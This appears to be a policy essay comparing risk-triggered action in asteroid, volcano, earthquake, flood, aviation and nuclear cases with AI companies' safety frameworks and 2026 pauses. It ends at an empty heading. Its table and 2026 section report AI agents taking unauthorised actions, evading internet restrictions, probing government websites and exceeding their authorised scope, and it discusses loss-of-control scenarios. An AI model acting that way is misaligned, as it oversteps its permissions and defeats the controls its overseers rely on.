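Asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024, was the first to set off a warning. Three centres calculated its orbit separately and compared results. According to IAWN (2025), the chance of an impact in December 2032 passed 1% on 27 January. Two days later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 km away. The UN passed the warning to its member states.

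The mission planners had more discretion because their threshold of 50 metres fell inside the asteroid's estimated size range. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that in early February they judged it too early for immediate action and decided to keep watching. IAWN agreed in advance to issue another notice if the probability rose above 10%, or an all-clear if it fell below 1%.

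The probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, or 2.8% by the European Space Agency's calculation. Observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it the next day. By 23 February it was 0.004%, and IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) a day later. A 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained for another year. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) excluded that and any impact on Earth in the next 100 years.

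ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this rise and fall a well-understood pattern. To see why in a simplified case, suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth covers about 13,000 km of the line, so the chance of an impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to 3.25%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. If further observations shorten the line to 100,000 km, the chance is 13% if the Earth is still on it and zero if not.

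Expecting a rise gives astronomers no reason to discount it, because the chance of a sudden drop to zero balances it exactly. In the example, the Earth has a 40% chance of staying on the line after the first shortening, which would raise the impact probability to 3.25%, and 0.4 × 3.25% is the original 1.3%.

The same reasoning limits how often a calibrated estimate can rise. If it starts at p, the chance that it ever reaches a higher level q is at most p/q. The 1.3% estimate therefore had at most a 13% chance of reaching the 10% needed for preparations on the ground. Most asteroids that set off the 1% warning will never reach the 10% threshold.

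Most asteroids that prompt a warning like the one for 2024 YR4 will also miss Earth. That warning was still justified, because the evidence available in January 2025 put the risk of impact above 1%. Similarly, in 2004 the estimated risk from the much larger asteroid Apophis reached almost 3%. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recall in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that images taken three months before Apophis was discovered ruled out most of that risk within days.

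### Volcanoes

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in July 1995. On 25 June 1997 it killed at least 19 people who had entered the exclusion zone against official advice. In September the island's volcano observatory recommended evacuating Salem, a settlement closer to the volcano than the north of the island. The observatory's probability estimates left officials unsure whether the north was safe.

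Scientists met in Antigua that December to assess the risk more fully. They estimated the probabilities of different kinds of eruption over the next six months, and analysts combined these with a count of the 4,089 remaining residents to simulate how many people might die. Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998), in *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, compared several policies:

| Where people live | At least one death in six months | At least ten deaths |
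|---|---|---|
| Where they lived in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Outside a strictly enforced exclusion zone | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Only in the far north | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |

The differences between the rows were more useful to officials than any single figure. Enforcing the existing zone would cut the chance of a death roughly 25-fold, while moving everyone to the far north would cut the remaining risk only by about half. If the scientists had overestimated the probability of every eruption by a factor of three, all the figures would be too high, but the policies would still rank in the same order.

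There was no agreed level of risk that would trigger an evacuation. Baxter and colleagues used a British medical scale on which an annual risk of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 counts as "moderate" and is perhaps only marginally tolerable. The risk to Salem's residents fell in that range. Officials could use the scale to discuss the risk, but it didn't require them to act.

Scientists repeated the exercise about every six months, using Cooke's classical model to weight the experts. A committee appointed by the British government took over in 2003 and still assesses the volcano every year, according to COMET's *Montserrat Volcano Observatory*. The observatory gives day-to-day advice on the hazard, and the civil authorities decide where people may live and work. Aspinall and Wadge, who worked on these assessments, report in *Risk assessment case history* (2015) that they could trace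 few if any changes in zone boundaries directly to the committee's advice, though most of the changes fitted the risks it had reported. The authorities never formally told the committee the reasons for their decisions.

Montserrat has something that panels on AI catastrophe lack, a long series of expert forecasts with known outcomes. Aspinall and Wadge checked 110 probabilities, most of them for events within a year. Of these, 75 concerned dangers to life, and 83% of the 75 had a positive Brier skill score:

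skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A positive score means only that the forecast beat the baseline, which Aspinall and Wadge describe as "uninformed". If the baseline gave every event even odds, a forecaster would beat it by giving more than a 50% chance to what then happened. Someone who gave a 40% chance to an event that never came would score 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were calibrated.

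The volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and the time of their review. Several later flows travelled further towards the populated areas and could easily have killed people without the access restrictions. It is harder to tell from the record whether officials could safely have kept more of the island open. The committee treats each assessment as valid only until the next significant event at the volcano. An estimate about AI could expire as quickly, because a new model may appear within weeks of a survey.

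### Earthquakes

In the months before April 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas from the ground, warned that a large one was coming. In late March his warnings alarmed people in Sulmona, about 50 km away, where no large earthquake followed. The authorities reported him for spreading panic.

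Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, then sent the national commission on major risks to L'Aquila. In a phone call that the police recorded, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. On 31 March his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. He was wrong, because small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one, and a swarm of them makes a large one more likely.

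Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, alleging that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people who might otherwise have slept outdoors that night, as many local families used to do after tremors. Prosecutors did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

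Officials in this case are better criticized for answering Giuliani's unfounded alarm with a reassurance that was also unfounded than for disbelieving him, since his warning had named the wrong town and the wrong week. They could have said that the chance of a large earthquake was much higher than usual but still small.

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan what forecasters could reliably do. The commission reported in 2011 that it had found no reliable way to predict individual earthquakes, including measuring radon. In statistical models of how earthquakes cluster, the short-term probability of a large one could rise by a factor of 100 or more, but it seldom exceeded 1% a day. The commission recommended publishing these probabilities routinely, so that people would know what was normal, and keeping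 the scientists who estimate the hazard separate from the officials who decide what to do.

Few expensive actions make sense at these probabilities. Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi (2010) compared the costs and benefits of short-term evacuation in L'Aquila and found that it would rarely be worthwhile, except perhaps for the weakest buildings on the worst ground. San Bernardino, California, later took a similarly limited step. In September 2016, after an earthquake swarm near the San Andreas Fault, the US Geological Survey put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the following week at between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100. The city closed its city hall, a building known to be vulnerable, for two days. No large earthquake followed, and the city lost two days of office work.

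New Zealand and the United States now regularly publish the probabilities of aftershocks. Officials still have to decide what to do, but when they try to reassure people, anyone can compare what they say with the published probability.

### Humanitarian aid

Aid agencies often have a usable forecast of a flood but receive most of their money after it. Some therefore agree beforehand which forecast will release how much money, and what they will spend it on. The UN's humanitarian office set up such a plan for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, with a trigger in two stages:

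- **Get ready:** a European flood model gives more than a 50% chance, up to 15 days ahead, that the river's flow will stay above a level it reaches about once in five years for three days.
- **Act:** the Bangladeshi flood centre forecasts, about five days ahead, that the water will rise at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

The river met the first condition on 4 July 2020 and the second a week later. A UN emergency fund provided about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households. The agencies and donors had decided how alarming a forecast had to be when they wrote the plan, so nobody had to make that judgment in July. Severe flooding followed. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared households that received the cash with similar ones that did not, and found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during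 the flood.

A forecast 15 days ahead leaves time to prepare but is less accurate than a shorter-range one, so it triggers only cheap work such as checking lists of recipients. The shorter-range forecast triggers the payments.

Planners judge such a trigger by its hit rate, the share of floods that set it off, and by how often it fires without a flood. If a river has four severe floods in 20 years, and a trigger fires six times and catches three of them, its hit rate is 75% and half of its payments are made when there is no flood. One success in Bangladesh is little evidence about either figure, because even a trigger that catches only 5% of floods has a 5% chance of catching the first. Planners can estimate both figures better by running the forecast model on weather from past years and counting the floods the trigger would have caught and the times it would have fired without one.

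They also have to decide how often they can accept acting in vain. If the forecasts are calibrated and money is released whenever the chance of a flood is exactly 50%, no flood will follow half the time. Erin Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2016) designed a similar system with the Uganda Red Cross, and set a separate forecast level for each action according to how often the organisation was willing to take that action in vain. Cash for poor families does some good even if the river stays low, whereas an unnecessary evacuation does harm and may make people ignore the next one.

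### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Aircraft designers work to one of the strictest numerical limits. American guidance from 1988 holds that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note. The figure comes from accident records. Large aircraft had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had around 100 possible failures of this severity and shared the risk equally among them:

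10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

A manufacturer cannot check this with test flights. By the rule of three, it would need three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft 1,000 years at 3,000 hours a year each. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

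A risk calculation can go wrong because of the assumptions it starts from. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds, so it didn't class a malfunction as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures didn't apply. After a crash in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that without changes there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The regulator reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash in March 2019 brought the number of deaths to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, which stayed grounded in the US for 20 months.

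Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. The 737 MAX shows a related weakness, because Boeing also had a large part in deciding which failures the strictest threshold covered.

Nuclear regulators usually set two limits and leave room for judgment between them. In Britain, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the decision depends on the cost of reducing the risk as well as on the estimate.

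The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its approach "risk-informed". Its staff compare a calculated risk with numerical guidelines, but they also require safety margins and several independent barriers against a radioactive release, even when the calculated risk is low. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulators as a rare case of using risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

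A decision that is informed but not settled by a risk estimate can still be a bad one. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. After weighing a risk estimate and the owner's arguments, the Commission let the plant run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The estimate had covered cracks but not a hole of that kind. A strict rule based on the same estimate would also have left out such holes. The draft order would have closed the plant seven weeks earlier.

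### Which of these does AI resemble?

How well a probability trigger can work depends on what the probability is based on, what the action costs, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether everyone accepts who decides.

| | Behind the number | Cost of acting | Undoing it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warning | Laws of motion, new observations | Very low | Easy, by an all-clear | IAWN, under agreed thresholds |
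| Montserrat evacuation | Monitoring, similar volcanoes, expert judgement | High | Partial, since many people leave for good | Civil authorities, with no agreed risk limit |
| Earthquake warning | Records of past earthquakes | Low to publish, high to evacuate | Mostly easy | Civil protection officials |
| Flood aid | River models and records | Moderate, with a fixed budget | Impossible, but recipients still benefit | Agencies and donors, in advance |
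| Grounding an aircraft or closing a reactor | Failure records and engineering models | High | Mostly easy | National regulators |
| Pausing AI over a forecast of catastrophe | Mostly expert judgement | Very high | Possible, but the delay remains | No settled international authority |

In these five fields, a number triggered an action almost automatically only when the action was cheap or its cost was capped in advance. Officials kept their discretion over evacuations, shutdowns and space missions, even where they had better evidence than any panel on AI. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the pattern makes sense because an action that costs little compared with the loss it could prevent is worth taking at a lower probability, and it matters less if the estimate is somewhat wrong.

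The Montserrat volcano is the closest match for AI catastrophe. Scientists there also relied on expert elicitation, acting on their forecasts was expensive, and nobody had agreed how much risk was tolerable. But unlike a panel forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2050, they could watch the volcano every day and knew within a year which of their forecasts had come true, and everyone knew which governments were responsible for the island.

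AI differs most from the asteroid case. In February 2025 astronomers knew roughly when better observations would arrive and how much these would reduce uncertainty about the orbit. They also had nearly eight years before the possible impact, so they lost little by waiting. Forecasters of AI risk have no date by which new evidence will bring the probability close to zero or one, and the systems they worry about keep changing while they wait.

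Reversibility is harder to judge. A government can end a pause, just as it can reopen a closed reactor, but companies don't get the lost months back, and a competitor that kept working may have moved ahead. Not pausing can be harder to reverse. An aviation regulator that wrongly lets an aircraft keep flying can still ground the fleet the next day, but no authority can recall every copy of a model's weights once a developer has published them.

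Smaller AI harms look more like floods or aircraft failures. Cybercrime, for example, has a record of losses, tests can measure some of the abilities criminals would use, and a first response such as notifying governments or adding safety tests is far less disruptive than a pause. For the gravest risks, Koessler and colleagues recommend an approach close to American nuclear practice. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which AI capabilities should require extra safeguards, and give the estimates a more direct role only if they become more reliable.

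## What triggers a pause or restriction of AI development today?

AI companies and governments base most of their rules on model capabilities, and few calculate a risk first. None of the twelve companies that have published safety frameworks has promised to pause when an expert panel's estimate of the probability of an incident exceeds a limit. The laws of the European Union, California and New York don't require such a pause either. Some of these rules could still incorporate such an estimate, and one OpenAI test works much like a probability threshold without a number.

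### What companies have promised

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have specified safeguards in place before releasing it or, at higher thresholds, before developing it further. The company pauses only if the safeguards aren't ready.

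*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. A few defined only the severity. xAI defined it as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said what probability of such harm would be unacceptable, so neither a 1% forecast nor a 20% forecast would have any consequence under their frameworks.

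On whether a company would clearly stop if its safeguards fell short, the highest score was 50%. Four companies reached it:

- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest capability level, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about releasing them. It has since dropped this promise.
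- Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The second company to build an equally dangerous model could escape such a rule.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The other eight scored 25% or less. Most of the frameworks hedge their pause conditions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and company executives usually make the final decision.

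These scores measure how the frameworks are worded rather than how companies behave, so a company with a vague framework might still pause readily. The assessors also applied their own standard. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit whose staff had proposed the risk-management model behind the criteria and which had helped write one of the twelve frameworks. Still, their point about wording is easy to confirm from the documents. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research as "substantially accelerating" it, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It later changed this to acceleration "from historical rates", which would be harder for an outsider to check.

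### When a company "cannot rule out" a capability

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each type of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it requires safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards during development too. Tests don't always show whether a model has reached a level. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI may treat the level as reached because it "cannot rule out" that the model has the capability.

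In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI classed the model as Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra two days later, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning because OpenAI's framework requires a halt only until suitable safeguards exist.

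This test triggers safeguards at a much lower probability than a demand for proof would. If testers see a 10% chance that a model can break into well-defended networks without human help, a company that has to rule the capability out would add safeguards, while one that waits for proof would not. But OpenAI's framework doesn't set a probability below which a capability counts as ruled out, so two teams that both estimated a 10% chance could reach opposite decisions.

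The 10% here is also the chance that a model has the capability, not the chance of a disaster. If a model with that capability had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance from this route would be 10% × 2%, or 0.2%. The company can act on the 10% without knowing how likely such a model is to cause a disaster.

The test may come to apply to almost every new model, which is its weakness. As models improve, they pass easy tests that earlier models failed, so those tests can no longer show that a model is harmless, and harder tests take longer to run.

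### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest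 safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Koessler and colleagues warned that risk thresholds create a similar incentive.

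Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to produce a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report does not have to include a probability, and no level of risk automatically stops work. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on the risk from other companies' models, the board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

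The commitments to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good |
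| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, for example, a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic clarified that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

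Under these rules, Anthropic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe could rise from 1% to 10% without triggering a delay. If Anthropic and a careless rival both had such models, neither commitment to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and its rival would have no strong safety case. The policy says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it leaves the decision to the company's leaders.

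Every company can use the argument from competition to justify continuing. For example, the work of five similar developers might together create a 5% chance of catastrophe. If any one stopped, its customers would move to the others, and the chance would fall only to 4.9%. Each could truthfully say that it adds just 0.1 percentage points, but if all five continued for that reason, the risk would stay at 5%. Anthropic recognises this problem and promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

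Williams and Freund initially criticized Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment. They argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn far more scrutiny than a report that admits a high risk and defends the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let the commitment seem firmer than it was. The first version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened it to cover any case where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

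Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's new policy more favourably after reading it more closely. They had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it also implies that nobody should have relied on the old one.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he attached no probability or procedure to this trigger. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice that he was wrong and then stop.

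### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no limit on it. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as loss of control or large-scale cyberattacks. They can use percentages and sums in euros, or words such as "unlikely" and "high".

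Each signatory also decides what risk is acceptable. It must define risk levels in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. If it finds the risk from a model unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced that risk. A company could therefore promise to stop whenever a panel's median risk estimate passed 1% a year, but the code does not require this. Forecasts have a clearer role in planning. Signatories must estimate when their models will reach the next risk level, and they may use surveys and combined forecasts to do so.

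Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the AI Act. The only condition is that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission may then evaluate the model. This rule gives expert judgement a more direct role than the others do, but the panel needs only a reasoned suspicion, not a probability, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

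Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company whose framework says only that it "may" pause is unlikely to violate it by continuing development.

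New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have set a risk threshold in words rather than numbers, by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and omits the ban.

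| | People harmed | Damage | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | One incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
| New York's 2025 bill | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention |
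| LEAP's smaller event | At least 50 killed | $100 billion | Any AI-driven event |

Forecasters could base resolution criteria on the Californian definition, because it sets numerical thresholds and counts only harm from a single incident. They would have to add a deadline and name someone to decide whether a model "materially" contributed to the harm. They would also have to accept its narrow list of causes, which would probably exclude an accidental blackout that killed 60 people. A $2 billion cyberattack by an unsupervised model would meet the Californian definition but not LEAP's.

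The US government has its own capability threshold for AI models. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), an executive order from early June 2026 told agencies to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get access.

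### What stopped work in 2026

Companies and the US government announced at least seven pauses or restrictions between June and September 2026:

| Date | Who acted | What they stopped or limited | Stated reason | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | National security | Government order |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Capability finding |
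| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Safety review after the Hugging Face attack | Incident |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Incident |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Access to Astra's full hacking abilities | Critical level reached | Capability finding |
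| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evaded internet restrictions | Incident |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Alignment test |

Nobody gave a probability of catastrophe as the reason for any of the seven pauses or restrictions. Three followed an incident, two a capability finding, one an alignment test and one a government order. These categories overlap. For example, OpenAI was already worried about Astra's capabilities when it announced its August training pause. The list leaves out delays that companies didn't disclose.

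The incidents led companies to act within weeks, but only after their agents had done something wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic's pause followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models had been running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Such exit conditions matter as much as the trigger, because without them a pause may end when the company runs out of patience.

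OpenAI's September pause had a less definite end. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reports also differed on what triggered the pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents probed US government websites.

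Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the company's August pause as a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the aim is to have enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than to delay for a fixed period. Axios doubted that the companies could take that time under market pressure.

Anthropic's next delay came on 30 November, without a preceding incident. The company paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The training delay gives the company six extra weeks for safety work, and Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to a particular risk. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research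 future ones. A fixed wait requires no probability estimate or capability test, but it is just as long for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Anthropic plans to publish a broader policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Will a government block a release?

LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an initial release by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Between 2028 and 2034, these figures imply a chance of about 16% to 18% each year if no restriction has happened yet.

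The Commerce Department's order of 12 June came too late to count because both models were already public. Its stated reasons might also have disqualified it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that the department cited national security concerns without defining them, so whoever judged the question would have had to decide whether these were safety grounds. OpenAI stopped an initial release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but no government had ordered it to. None of the seven events in the table would have resolved the question as "yes".

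Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited the Commission's new powers under Article 93 and Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities already existed. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

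The same institute's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, so they considered a government restriction over 160 times as likely. They evidently expect governments to act on something much less severe than a catastrophe.

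## Should an elicited probability be allowed to trigger a pause?

A probability alone does not show whether a pause is worth its cost. That also depends on how much damage the event would do, how much of the risk the pause would remove, and what people would give up for it. For a government that wants to keep expected losses as low as possible, a pause pays if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm during the period that the pause affects, r is the share of that risk that the pause removes, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the pause. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which pausing pays, C / (r × L).

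In a hypothetical example, a pause costs $200 billion and the disaster would cost $20 trillion. The pause is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is above 5% and the pause removes a fifth of the risk, or if the probability is above 2% and the pause removes half. Two officials who both accept a forecast of 3% can therefore disagree about whether to pause because they expect a pause to remove different shares of the risk. Someone who expects a 10% risk but thinks a pause would remove only a twentieth of it should value the pause at $100 billion, the same as someone who expects a 1% risk and thinks a pause would remove half. Surveys of AI risk usually include a question about the probability of disaster but seldom one about how much of that risk a pause would remove.

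### How much risk would a pause remove?

Nobody has measured r for AI development. It depends mainly on how much safety research achieves in the extra time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds an economic model around the group's judgements. In its main scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all programming to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut this chance to 40%, so r is about 47%.

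If safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, Gan's formula would give a risk of about 57% after the pause, and r would fall to about 24%. If safety research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%.

The increase comes from distinguishing two dangers. The danger of operating a model adds up with every month of use, while the danger of training a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. A pause only postpones the danger from training unless researchers learn something useful in the meantime, and the danger from operating existing models continues throughout.

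The timing of the pause therefore matters. At the start of Gan's scenario, waiting a year carries less than a 2% chance of catastrophe. At the end, when the models are far more capable, waiting one month would carry more than a 40% chance. A trigger that fires only once the danger is obvious could start a pause too late to help. The contrast is sharp partly because Gan assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months, which leaves little risk for a late pause to reduce.

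A pause can also move development to companies or countries that don't take part. Suppose the developers who pause account for 80% of the risk, and the pause halves their contribution. This alone would remove 40% of the total risk. But if rivals expand and their contribution doubles from 20% to 40% of the original total, r is only 20%. If the rivals' contribution triples, r is zero, and no probability is high enough to justify the pause. If it more than triples, r is negative, and a higher p strengthens the case against pausing.

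Gan treats competition as a deadline. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped, so the leaders can spend at most 30 months on development that would otherwise take 18. Without new safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the scenario's cap allows. Even if all computing power went into safety research, each halving of the danger would take 2.9 months, so getting down to the cap would take at least 17 months. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. A regulator would have to commit to both before anyone knew how productive the research was.

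### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

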